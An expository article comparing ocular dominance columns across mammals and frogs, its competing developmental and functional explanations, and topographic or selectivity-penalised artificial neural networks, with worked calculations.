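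Gene staining had shown only vague clusters in mice. Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, used calcium imaging on nine mice. Their microscope covered about a square millimetre at once, or about half of the region that receives signals from both eyes. The lightly anaesthetised mice saw gratings drifting in eight directions, through one eye at a time. In layer 4, about 5,800 cells per mouse responded, and 24% of them preferred the eye on the same side as the imaged hemisphere. The average score was 0.31 on a scale from −1 (same-side eye only) to +1 (opposite eye only), so the opposite eye dominated.

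An algorithm then searched for places where cells that preferred the same-side eye were unusually dense. It found two or three clusters per mouse, with an average size of 162 micrometres, less than half the width of a macaque stripe. The average score was −0.07 near the centre of a cluster and rose with distance from it, towards values that indicate a preference for the opposite eye.

Such an algorithm will also find clusters in noise, because randomly scattered points are denser in some places than in others. Goltstein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the scores assigned to cells at random, the cells moved to random positions, or the cluster centres placed at random. None of these produced clusters with scores like the real ones.

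The real map could still have looked more clustered than the scrambled ones even if the cells inside the binocular region were thoroughly mixed. The microscope's field was about 1.2 millimetres wide and the binocular region only about 0.8, so the field included cortex that serves the opposite eye alone. Scrambling the whole field destroys the coarse division between these two regions as well as any fine pattern. To rule out this explanation, the researchers swapped scores only between pairs of cells a fixed short distance apart, from 50 to 250 micrometres. This preserved the coarse division but destroyed the fine arrangement, and the comparison showed that the clusters came from the fine arrangement.

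To see whether the clusters were columns, the researchers imaged 37 planes, from 170 to 530 micrometres below the surface, with about 24,000 responsive cells per mouse. Cells above and below a layer 4 cluster were also more biased towards the same-side eye than cells a little further out. The overall pattern lined up between layer 4 and the layers next to it. Near the top of the cortex the alignment was less certain, and the best match was not statistically significantly closer to the expected position than in locally scrambled maps. Clusters also appeared in a second line of mice, in which only layer 4 cells carried the indicator, and in the original data when the researchers processed them with different software.

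It is unclear how much these clusters have in common with a macaque's stripes. A score of −0.07 is close to an even balance between the eyes, and responses to the opposite eye were no weaker inside the clusters than outside. Input from the same-side eye seems to be added there without displacing input from the other eye. Goltstein and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the clusters as places for binocular processing in a cortex that otherwise favours the opposite eye. They think it is too early to say whether mice and monkeys have the same structure.

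### What "absent" means on a species list

Takahata concludes that ocular dominance columns are universal among mammals, except in squirrel monkeys and tree shrews. Tree shrews, small mammals that resemble squirrels, send the two eyes' signals to different layers of the visual cortex instead of neighbouring strips, an arrangement nobody has reported in any other species. Electrode recordings, tracers and gene staining all show this separation by layer. If animals benefit from keeping the signals apart before combining them, tree shrews may get that benefit without stripes.

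Older lists marked stripes as "absent" in a species when a particular method, often a tracer or an enzyme stain, had shown nothing. Another method later showed something in owl monkeys, marmosets, rats and mice. This doesn't imply that every animal has stripes, since sensitive gene staining showed none in the five squirrel monkeys of *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*. "Present" now also covers a wider range of structures, from macaque stripes whose layer 4C cells respond to only one eye to mouse clusters whose cells respond to both almost equally.

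These corrections weaken the 2005 argument without reversing it. Mice use the differences between the two eyes' images to judge distance, so they were evidence that stripes and depth vision are unrelated until they stopped counting as a species without stripes. But even with the revised list, nobody has found an ability that separates species with stripes from those without. Very few species without stripes remain on that list, so comparing species can now settle little about what explains stripes.

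### Competition between the eyes

The explanation with the most direct experimental support is competition between incoming fibres. Growing nerve fibres from both eyes follow the same molecular cues to their rough destination, so fibres that carry signals about the same spot in the visual field head for the same place. Neighbouring cells in one retina tend to fire together, while cells in different eyes do so less reliably. A connection grows stronger when it is active at the same time as the cell it contacts, a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

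A minimal calculation shows why these conditions separate the eyes. Let $w_L$ and $w_R$ be the strengths of the left and right eyes' connections to one cortical cell. Let $c_s$ measure how closely signals from the same eye match one another, and $c_d$ how closely signals from different eyes match. Under Hebb's rule $w_L$ grows in proportion to $c_s w_L + c_d w_R$, and $w_R$ in proportion to $c_s w_R + c_d w_L$. If the cell can support only a fixed total, so that both strengths shrink by the same amount to make room, the difference $D = w_L - w_R$ follows

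$$\frac{dD}{dt} = (c_s - c_d)\,D, \qquad D(t) = D_0\, e^{(c_s - c_d)t}.$$

Any small initial bias $D_0$ towards one eye therefore grows unless the two eyes' signals match perfectly, and it grows faster the less they match. Neighbouring cells influence one another and tend to end up dominated by the same eye, so monocular cells group into patches. The molecular cues prevent either eye from taking over a large area, because each eye's fibres still have to cover the whole scene.

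Exponential growth of the initial bias might help explain the squirrel monkeys. If competition stops at a certain age, an animal in which $(c_s - c_d)t$ has reached 5 will have magnified its initial bias about 150 times, and one in which it has reached 2 only about 7 times. A modest difference between two animals could then determine whether stripes appear. This explanation is a sketch, and the real numbers are unknown.

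In 1978 Martha Constantine-Paton and Margaret Law implanted a third eye in frog embryos. A frog's main visual centre is the tectum, in the midbrain, and each half of it normally receives fibres almost entirely from the opposite eye. The third eye's fibres had to share half of the tectum with those of a normal eye, and the two sets separated into alternating stripes. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* notes that stripes also form if a surgeon removes half of the tectum, which forces both normal eyes to share the other half. Since each half usually serves one eye, it is unlikely to contain a molecular plan for sorting the fibres of two eyes into stripes.

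If competition separates fibres, those with matching signals should stay mixed. Elliott, Houston and Fritzsch (2015), in *Sensory afferent segregation in three-eared frogs resemble the dominance columns*, tested this with balance signals by giving frog embryos a third ear. In some animals the extra ear had the same orientation as its neighbour, so both would register a head movement in much the same way. In others they rotated it by 90 degrees. In both cases, the two ears' fibres ended in the same part of the hindbrain. In the animals they measured, the fibres' overlap averaged 98% when the ears were aligned and 21% when the extra ear was rotated.

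Elliott and colleagues did not record the ears' activity, so the mismatch in signals is an inference from the rotation. The rotated ear's fibres also always lay on the inner side of the normal ear's. If chance alone decided which ear's fibres won each spot, the rotated ear's would sometimes have lain on the outer side, so something else, perhaps where they entered the brain, probably influenced the arrangement. Tadpoles with a rotated ear spent about 35% of the first ten seconds swimming on their sides, upside down or in some other abnormal position, compared with about 1% for those with aligned ears. The mismatched signals probably caused both the abnormal swimming and the neat separation of the two ears' inputs.

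Two other observations fit this explanation. In some burrowing vertebrates, fibres from both eyes reach each half of the midbrain but do not separate. *Primary sensory map formations reflect unique needs and molecular cues* connects this with the role of patterned activity. A conference abstract, *Exploring the influence of binocular anti-coactivation on ocular dominance column formation*, reports columns beyond the primary visual cortex in animals raised so that their two eyes were active at different times.

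The timing of development is harder to explain this way. Rats have patchy inputs before their eyes open, but the retina generates waves of activity before birds and mammals can see, and these could provide the necessary correlations. However, Takahata cites evidence that fibres from different geniculate layers already end in separate patches of cortex before fibres from the retina have reached the geniculate, so signals from the eyes cannot have caused this separation. Molecular attraction might have, but searches for the molecules have found none that work. Perhaps an early molecular process sets up a rough pattern which competition then sharpens. Closing one eye in a young rat enlarges the other eye's patches, so vision clearly has some influence.

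### Shorter wiring

Another explanation is that stripes save space and energy. Cells that respond alike tend to connect with one another, and putting them close together shortens the fibres between them.

Suppose a cell needs $n$ connections, all with cells that prefer its own eye, and that there are $\rho$ cells per unit of cortical area. Deep inside a stripe, every neighbour is suitable, so the nearest $n$ partners lie within a radius of $\sqrt{n/(\pi\rho)}$. In an even mixture of the two eyes' cells, only half of the neighbours are suitable, so the partners are spread over twice the area. The radius and the average connection length are therefore greater by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%. If the cell instead needs equal numbers of partners from each eye, the mixture is already the best layout, because a cell inside a stripe would need connections across the border.

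Wiring economy therefore predicts stripes where cells connect mainly within their own eye's group and a mixture where they connect equally with both. Squirrel monkeys partly fit this prediction, because their cells combine the two eyes more than a macaque's do, so stripes would save them less wiring. But Adams and Horton found that, outside layer 4C, cells combined the two eyes to a similar degree in squirrel monkeys with and without stripes, so wiring economy does not obviously explain the difference in layout. The two groups may still differ in their wiring, since the recordings measured responses and not connections. Mice are also hard to explain this way. Goltstein and colleagues found an eye-specific pattern in mouse cortex, although modelling work on wiring that they cite had predicted none.

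Under the economy explanation, unlike the others, the stripes have a benefit that tests of eyesight would miss. Two animals could have the same connections and see equally well while one used more tissue and energy for its fibres. The failure to find a visual ability that varies with the stripes is therefore not evidence against such a benefit.

### Room to sort the incoming fibres

A third group of researchers explains stripes by the amount of cortex available. In *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain*, Najafian, Koch and colleagues (2022) start with four kinds of fibre, which signal the onset of light or of dark in either eye. If 32 fibres cover eight positions in the scene, each position gets only one fibre of each kind, so there is nothing to group. With 512 fibres, each position gets 16 of each kind and needs a larger piece of cortex. Within that piece, fibres from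 the same eye can sit together while still serving the same position as the rest. The model sorts the fibres by position, then by eye, then by light or dark. It leaves open whether molecules or competition do the sorting, so it mainly explains when stripes can form.

The account predicts clear stripes in animals with many fibres and much cortex for each point in the scene, and mixing in animals with few fibres and little cortex per point. Macaques fit well. Takahata estimates that a macaque's primary visual cortex is about 30 times the size of its geniculate, while a rat's is about 1.5 times. *Scientists explain the origin of brain mapping diversity for eye dominance* (Medical Xpress, 2019) describes an earlier version that covered stripes in humans and macaques, blobs in carnivores, and no pattern in rodents and rabbits. That version also linked differences within a species to how much cortex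 each animal has per point. Squirrel monkeys could test this, since those with stripes should have more cortex per point than those without.

Rodents are the main difficulty for the explanation based on room in the cortex. Takahata objects that pigmented rats have clear patches in a very small binocular region, so room cannot be the only factor. Goltstein and colleagues looked for the predicted relation in mice. The clusters did not use more cortex for each part of the scene than the surrounding areas did, and mice with more cortex per degree of the scene did not have more clusters. The second result is weak because, with nine mice, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would be statistically significant. The clusters also bore no clear relation to the map of the scene, though sorting within each position should produce one.

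### Two meanings of "function"

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin wrote about the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces left where a dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome on such arches leaves these spaces, but the mosaics in St Mark's fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin used the example to warn biologists not to assume that natural selection had favoured a trait for whatever it now does.

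The function of a trait can mean what it contributes now or the effect for which selection favoured it. A spandrel that holds a mosaic has a function only in the first sense. The remains of eyes in a blind cave fish have one only in the second, because selection once favoured the eyes for seeing but they no longer let the fish see. Haueis reports that sceptics call columns a functionally insignificant by-product of development, which combines a claim about the columns' origin ("by-product") with a claim about what they contribute now ("insignificant").

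Three-eyed frogs develop stripes although none of their ancestors had a third eye, so selection cannot have favoured stripes as a way to share a tectum with one. Stripes can evidently form without being selected for. This doesn't prove that a macaque's stripes formed the same way, since selection could have widened or sharpened a pattern that began as a by-product. It also doesn't establish whether the stripes help the frog use its third eye.

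Takahata, by contrast, uses rats to argue that the patches may help animals survive. Brown Norway rats, a strain close to wild rats, have patches too, and he takes this as a sign of such a benefit. But if stripes or patches form whenever the two eyes' fibres compete for the same tissue, wild rats would have them whether they helped or not. His stronger argument is that the patches interrupt the rat's map of the visual scene, and selection should tend to remove a harmful interruption that brings no benefit. That argument would be convincing only if someone showed that the interruption harms the rat's vision and that rats could lose the patches without losing something else they need.

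Horton and Adams mainly argue that the columns contribute nothing now. Their evidence from visual abilities supports a weaker claim: nobody has identified an ability for which every species needs the stripes, and a structure that is not needed may still be used. The evidence also does not settle why the stripes arose, because selection could have favoured shorter wiring without any effect on eyesight.

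Goltstein and colleagues suggest looking at individual mice, whose clusters vary in strength. An experimenter could image the clusters in a living mouse and test how well the same mouse judges distance with both eyes. This would avoid waiting for a squirrel monkey with stripes in the right places. The experiment would also need to control for tuning, because a mouse with strong clusters may have more cells that respond to the same-side eye, and those cells could improve its depth vision even if they were scattered. The experimenter would therefore need to compare mice with similar numbers of these cells, clustered in some mice and scattered in others.

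## Networks trained to arrange their units in maps

Comparing the same units in different layouts is easy in an artificial network, though very hard with cells in mice. In an ordinary layer, the layout makes no difference, because the output does not depend on the order of the units.

Take a layer with two units, A and B, and the input $x = (3, 1)$. A has incoming weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 2. B has incoming weights 1 and 1, so its sum is 4. Each unit keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so the activations are 2 and 4. A unit in the next layer multiplies A's activation by 5 and B's by −1, adds the products and gets 6. If A and B trade places and take all their weights with them, it still gets 6:

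$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = 6 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, the trade reorders the rows of $W_1$ and the columns of $W_2$ together. Reordering only the rows would give 18, but that would rewire the network, because A's activation would be multiplied by B's outgoing weight.

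A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders, and all of them compute the same thing, so training on a task alone does not favour an order that puts similar units together. A researcher can still add a map afterwards by placing the units on a grid and swapping them until neighbours respond alike. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) point out in *TopoNets* that rearranging a trained network this way leaves its representations unchanged. Such a map is present but provably unused, because a copy of the network with its units in random order gives the same output for every input.

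### Making position count during training

In a topographic network, the designers give the units positions and make those positions affect training. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, did this with an image-recognition network they call the TDANN, short for topographic deep artificial neural network. The units of each layer lie on a flat sheet, whose size depends on the matching area of human visual cortex. For two units $i$ and $j$ in the same neighbourhood, let $r_{ij}$ be the correlation between their responses to a batch of images and $d_{ij}$ the distance between them. The penalty for a layer is

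$$S = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\!\left(r_{ij},\ \frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right),$$

where the outer correlation runs over all pairs in the neighbourhood. Training minimises the task error plus $\alpha S$ for each layer, so $\alpha$ sets how much the map counts.

Suppose three units A, B and C lie at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line. A and B have a response correlation of 0.9, B and C of 0.5, and A and C of 0.1. Correlation falls with distance, so the penalty is only 0.02. If B and C swap positions, the network's output stays the same, but the most similar pair is now the furthest apart and the penalty rises to 1.98, close to its maximum of 2.

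That trade is not possible during training, because Margalit and colleagues fix the units' positions beforehand. They first train a network on the task alone, then swap its units around until neighbours respond similarly to striped patterns. Next, they freeze the positions, reset the weights to random values and train again with the penalty, which the network can now lower only by changing its weights.

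In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) applied the same penalty, halved, to a small language model, with the 784 units of each layer on a 28 by 28 grid. They gave each layer a different random assignment of units to grid positions, because otherwise the model lowered the penalty by passing one spatial pattern from layer to layer.

TopoNets, which include both image and language networks, compare weights instead of responses. Let $C_i$ be the sheet of values that the units' $i$-th incoming weights form, and $C_i'$ a blurred copy of it. The penalty is

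$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{C_i \cdot C_i'}{\lVert C_i\rVert\,\lVert C_i'\rVert},$$

which is lowest when blurring makes no difference, that is, when neighbours have nearly the same weights.

*Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model that limits units to local connections and needs no penalty for differences between neighbouring units. Both approaches borrow from the theory that cortical stripes reduce the amount of nerve fibre needed, using similarity between neighbours or short connections as a stand-in for saving nerve fibre.

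The largest of these networks is Topo-Omni, which AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues built from an existing model that handles video, sound and text (*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, 2026). They placed all its layers on one continuous sheet, so the penalty also applies to units from different layers or senses.

### Which maps appear

None of the image networks receives input from two eyes, so none can develop ocular dominance columns, but they do develop other maps known from the visual cortex. In an early layer of the TDANN, the line tilt that units respond to most changes smoothly across the sheet and rotates around points called pinwheels, as it does in macaques. The TDANN has 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per unit of area (the square of the spacing between columns), compared with about 3.1 in macaques. A later layer has patches of units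 that respond most to faces, bodies or places, and the number and size of these patches match those in the human brain. It also has patches for objects, which are absent from the human data.

The penalty alone doesn't produce these patches. The TDANN learns without labels, by training to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same. When Margalit and colleagues trained it to name labelled objects instead, with a penalty of the same strength, the patches disappeared.

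In TopoLM, units that respond more to verbs cluster together, as do units that respond more to nouns. Rathi and colleagues measured this with Moran's I, which is near 0 when neighbours are unrelated and near 1 when they are almost alike. The value was 0.48 in TopoLM, 0.11 in the same model trained without the penalty, and 0.96 in human brain scans. Because a scanner averages over many cells, they also blurred the networks' activations to imitate one. This raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the unpenalised model's to 0.60. Much of the clustering in a blurred map can therefore come from the blurring, and the comparison with the unpenalised model is better evidence than the resemblance to the brain.

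Researchers have applied the same method to other parts of the visual system, with mixed results. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) reports pinwheels for the direction of motion in a layer modelled on the cortical area MT. But *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* finds that TDANNs reproduce the division between living and non-living things on the underside of the visual cortex, but not the layout on its side, which reflects how people act on objects.

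### What the penalty costs and what it buys

Most of the networks do slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

| Network and test | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues: naming objects in images | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Rathi and colleagues: preferring grammatical sentences | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Rathi and colleagues: other language tasks, after further training | 0.68 | 0.65 |
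| AlKhamissi and colleagues: questions about images, sound and text | 43.8% | 43.7% |

Rathi and colleagues compare a single TopoLM with a single twin, so gaps of a few points in either direction may be partly due to chance differences between training runs. TopoLM is somewhat worse at predicting the next word. Its average error is 3.075, compared with the twin's 2.966, which means it gives the correct word about 10% less probability on average.

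In the TDANN, object recognition gets steadily worse as the penalty's weight, $\alpha$, rises, and at high values the maps deteriorate too. Deb and colleagues trained image networks at six penalty strengths, and the strongest reduced accuracy by 25% from the baseline. But when their penalty and the TDANN's were applied to comparable layers, theirs reduced accuracy less, by 3% in the TopoNet compared with 6% in the TDANN.

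In return, the TDANN would need less wiring. Margalit and colleagues added imaginary fibres between neighbouring layers until every active unit had one nearby, and the total length of fibre fell as $\alpha$ rose. Shorter wiring could save an animal tissue and energy, but it makes no difference to the network itself, because a computer stores and multiplies the same weights whatever positions the units are assigned.

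TopoNets are easier to compress on a computer. Deb and colleagues shrank the sheets of weights in a language model by 80%, much as one shrinks a photograph. This reduced the whole model from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million, and the topographic versions kept their performance much better than the ordinary one. Shrinking works because neighbours have similar weights, so a few can stand in for many. Shuffling the units first would leave the similar weights in the network, and sorting the units would make the same compression possible again, so the benefit of the map is that no sorting is needed.

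How well the TDANN matches brain data depends on the measure. When Margalit and colleagues predicted brain responses from weighted mixtures of units, the TDANN did no better than networks without the penalty. When they paired single units with single voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures, the TDANN did clearly better. This pairing ignores where the units lie on the sheet, so the improvement must come from the penalty changing what individual units respond to, as well as their layout.

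### Why an accuracy difference does not isolate the layout

A penalised network could in principle compute exactly what an unpenalised one does, with its units rearranged to lower the penalty, because their order doesn't affect performance on the task. Let $S^*$ be the lowest penalty that any arrangement of the unpenalised network's units would give. If training reaches a penalty below $S^*$, the units' responses must have changed. One way to reach such a low penalty is to make neighbouring units respond more alike than they would if trained on the task alone, which leaves fewer distinct responses for the next layer to use.

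Margalit and colleagues found signs of this in the TDANN. In its early layer, 20 to 31% of units were sharply tuned to the tilt of a line, compared with 35 to 50% without the penalty. (The figure for macaques is 45%, so here the penalty made the match to the brain worse.) They also measured effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's responses vary. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th independent direction, it equals

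$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The measure equals 10 for ten equal variances and is near 1 for one large variance and nine tiny ones. In the later layer, its value was 27.8 without the penalty and 13.2 with the penalty, compared with 16.7 in the human brain.

These changes can occur even without a good map. An older penalty requires the correlation between two units to equal a fixed function of their distance, instead of just falling as distance grows. At the same $\alpha$, it reduced the dimensionality further, to 6.5, but produced a much less smooth face map (0.13 against 0.44). Because the network with the poorer map lost more dimensions, the presence of a spatial penalty is not enough reason to attribute the loss to the map.

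The networks that score 48.5% and 43.9% therefore differ in tuning and connections as well as layout. Comparing squirrel monkeys with macaques poses the same difficulty, because monkeys without stripes still have monocular cells, but far fewer. In the network, however, the layout can be changed on its own. Giving the units of a trained TDANN new random positions removes the map but leaves accuracy at 43.9%, because only the training penalty depends on the positions. The trained network therefore does not use the layout, although the layout influenced how it learned.

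Topo-Omni's design nearly separates the map from the rest of the computation. After each layer, a matrix $W$ converts the activations into values on the sheet, and its pseudo-inverse $W^{+}$ converts them back. If $W$ is invertible, $W^{+}W$ is the identity, so the activations return unchanged. Much of the map can therefore form through changes to $W$ that don't affect the rest of the computation, which may be why AlKhamissi and colleagues measured no loss of accuracy. Shuffling the sheet with a permutation $P$ also doesn't affect the returned activations, since $(PW)^{+}PW = W^{+}W$.

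### Interfering with a cluster

AlKhamissi and colleagues took the most face-selective 10% of units in Topo-Omni's face region and pushed their activations away from the pattern that faces normally produce. The model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces but kept most of its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Pushing 15% of the face units in the opposite direction made it report a face for nearly every picture. The researchers conclude that the face regions are not a mere side effect.

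The experiment is good evidence that the model uses units tuned to faces, but not that it uses their grouping, because suppressing the same units would have the same effect if they were scattered over the sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that similar interventions work in networks without maps. Grouping makes the units a compact target. This matters for an electrode or a stroke, which affects whatever cells lie together, but nothing similar happens to a network unless an experimenter chooses units by location.

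Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, come closer to testing the grouping, because they compare networks trained with and without a penalty on the sum of squared differences between neighbouring units' weights. For each of 20 kinds of object, they found the 16 units that responded most strongly to it. They then patched those units' activations from a picture of the object into a picture of something else and measured how much the network's scores changed. Without the penalty, the effect was 1.68 times that of patching 16 random units. With a strong penalty, it was 2.79 times, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

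Ranka and colleagues describe the sets of 16 units as topographic clusters, but they chose the units by activity, not position. Two random units on the grid lie 10.6 steps apart on average. Units in the chosen sets averaged 10.6 steps apart without the penalty and 9.9 with the strong penalty, so they were barely clustered even then. A weaker penalty raised the patching effect to 2.27, although the units were no closer together than expected by chance. The effect can therefore grow without detectable grouping, which suggests that the penalty works by changing the units' weights.

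The size of the increase is also less certain than it looks, because the 60 values at each strength come from only three networks. A comparison of the networks' averages was not statistically significant ($p = 0.08$).

### "Lobes" among sparse autoencoder features

Some claims about spatial grouping concern networks whose designers gave the units no positions. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied about 16,000 features that a sparse autoencoder found in the middle of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. They report that features for mathematics and computer code form a "lobe", which they compare to the lobes in brain scans.

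They defined the lobes without reference to position. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active within the same stretch of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). An algorithm then grouped features that tended to be active together. With three groups, one was most active on code and mathematics, another on chat and other short texts, and another on scientific papers.

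In this work, a feature's position is the direction it adds to the model's activations, and two features are close if the angle between their directions is small. Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether features from the same lobe are close. They regrouped the features by angle alone and compared the two groupings, and they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. The results lay 954 and 74 standard deviations from what shuffled labels and random directions gave. This rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the association is strong, because with thousands of features even a weak association can lie many standard deviations from chance.

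A lobe of mathematics features could arise from only a weak similarity between them. Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1, made up of 0.3 of a shared "mathematics" direction plus a larger part unrelated to the other features. Two such features have a cosine of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so they are almost perpendicular. But Gemma 2's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where the cosine between random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. A classifier could therefore find this lobe easily, even though 91% of each feature's squared length would come from its own part. It is unknown whether the real lobes arise this way, and Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

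The angle between two features is not bookkeeping, as a unit's place in a list is. A later unit with weights $w$ receives $w \cdot d_i$ from a feature with direction $d_i$ at unit strength. For two directions of length 1 whose cosine is $c$,

$$|w \cdot d_i - w \cdot d_j| \le \lVert w\rVert \sqrt{2 - 2c}.$$

If $c$ is 0.99, the two inputs can differ by at most 0.14 times the length of $w$, so the later unit can barely distinguish the features. If $c$ is 0.09, the limit is 1.35 times the length of $w$, close to the 1.41 for perpendicular directions. This kind of closeness has more to do with connections than with layout, and it could affect what the model does, but only if the angles are small enough.

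Li and colleagues measured which features are active together and how their directions relate, but they report no experiment that alters a lobe. If removing all the mathematics features made the model fail at mathematics, that would show that the model uses the features, as with Topo-Omni's faces, but not that it uses their grouping. A better first experiment would remove only what the features in a lobe share, such as the "mathematics" direction in the calculation, and leave the rest of each feature in place. If this harmed the model no more than removing an equally large but unrelated direction, the grouping would probably be a by-product. Much greater harm could mean that the model needs the features to lie close together, or only that it uses information carried by the shared direction, for instance that the text is mathematical. Telling these apart would take a second model with the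 same features at wider angles. A training penalty could push the directions apart, but it might also change the features, as the penalty in the TDANN changed the tuning of its units.

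## Image classifiers trained without class-selective units

A training penalty can also act on tuning directly, without any map. An image classifier is a network that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck". Many classifiers contain units that respond mostly to one class, and researchers have often used these units to explain what a network does because they are easy to interpret. Researchers can test whether classifiers need them by penalising selectivity throughout training and measuring how well the resulting network performs. Nobody has done the equivalent experiment in monkeys, which would be to raise animals in a way that prevents stripes from forming. The squirrel monkeys without stripes lack them naturally.

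### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. Let $m_1$ be a unit's mean response to the class that excites it most, and $m_2$ its mean response to all the other classes. The selectivity index is

$$\frac{m_1 - m_2}{m_1 + m_2}.$$

Responses in these networks are never negative, so the index runs from 0 (the same average response to every class) to 1 (a response to one class only). Most networks in this section are convolutional, meaning a unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture. Its response to a picture is its average output over those positions.

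A unit whose mean response is 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has an index of $(6-2)/(6+2) = 0.5$. An index of 0.5 therefore means that a unit responds three times as strongly to the class it responds to most as it does to the others. In one of the networks below, the average index is 0.35, which corresponds to a response about twice as strong, so most units are far from being detectors of a single class.

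A unit with a low index can still be informative. For example, a unit that responds with 6 to each of five kinds of animal and with 0 to each of five kinds of vehicle separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its $m_2$ is $24/9 \approx 2.7$ and its index is only 0.38.

### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective units matter most by setting single units to zero in three networks and measuring how much the error rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was close to zero, at 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. A larger network trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes,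 also showed no sign that selective units mattered more. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks by studying such units might be misleading.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a unit affects accuracy on each class. One of their networks recognises 365 kinds of place and has a unit that responds to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

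Every class had the same number of test pictures, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. Youth hostels contribute $23/365 \approx 0.06$ points and bedrooms about 0.04, together roughly half of the total. Losing one class completely would add at most 0.27 points to the overall drop.

This arithmetic explains why the two studies seem to disagree. If removing unit A lowers accuracy by 50 points on waterfalls and has no effect on other places, while removing unit B lowers it by half a point on every class, the overall drop is 0.14 points for A and 0.5 for B. B then looks more than three times as important, but judged by the worst-hit class, A is a hundred times as important. Morcos and colleagues used an overall measure. Zhou and colleagues used both measures on the same network and found that removing a more selective unit did less damage overall but more damage to the worst-hit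 class. The importance of a selective unit therefore depends on whether the task is to recognise places in general or one kind of place, such as bedrooms.

The largest of 365 accuracy drops will be large partly by chance, so the class-by-class measure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues mixed the units of a layer by a random rotation, set one of the resulting directions to zero, and rotated back. This reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class less than removing an actual unit did. They also removed several units together, choosing those whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing ten of these lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

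These ablation experiments are good evidence that the network uses particular units to recognise particular classes. They can't show whether it needed to develop such units, because they remove a unit from a network that learned to work with it. A small effect is also ambiguous, since other units may carry the same information.

### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, put the index into the training objective. A classifier normally learns by minimising its classification error $E$. Their networks minimised

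$$E - \alpha\, \overline{SI},$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over the layers. A negative $\alpha$ makes selectivity costly and a positive one rewards it. The output layer was exempt, because each of its units stands for a class and has to be selective.

They trained 20 networks from different random starting points at each setting. They used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, to train ResNet18, and CIFAR-10 to train ResNet20 and a version of VGG16.

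| Network | Average index without penalty | Average index with penalty | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2 points |
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | −1 point |

ResNet18 was most accurate with moderately reduced class selectivity, which raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Its accuracy suffered only when the selectivity index fell below about 0.10. ResNet20 classified nearly as well as usual with almost no class-selective units. Its index was 0.01, which means that a typical unit responded about 2% more strongly to the class that activated it most than to the rest.

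Rewarding selectivity did much more harm. ResNet18's accuracy fell even at the weakest setting and was about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. To test whether the reward had simply produced dead units, which respond to nothing, Leavitt and Morcos switched to an activation function that prevents them, and accuracy still fell. Perhaps strong selectivity prevents classes from sharing units. A unit tuned to wheels can help with cars, trucks and bicycles, but for its index to approach 1, it must respond to only one of them.

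The results for lowered selectivity show that highly selective units are not needed for normal accuracy, at least in these networks and on these pictures. The title's claim that selectivity is harmful has weaker support. Only one of the three networks improved, by two points. Many constraints on training improve a network's accuracy on new pictures by making it harder to memorise the training pictures, and the gain might come from that general effect.

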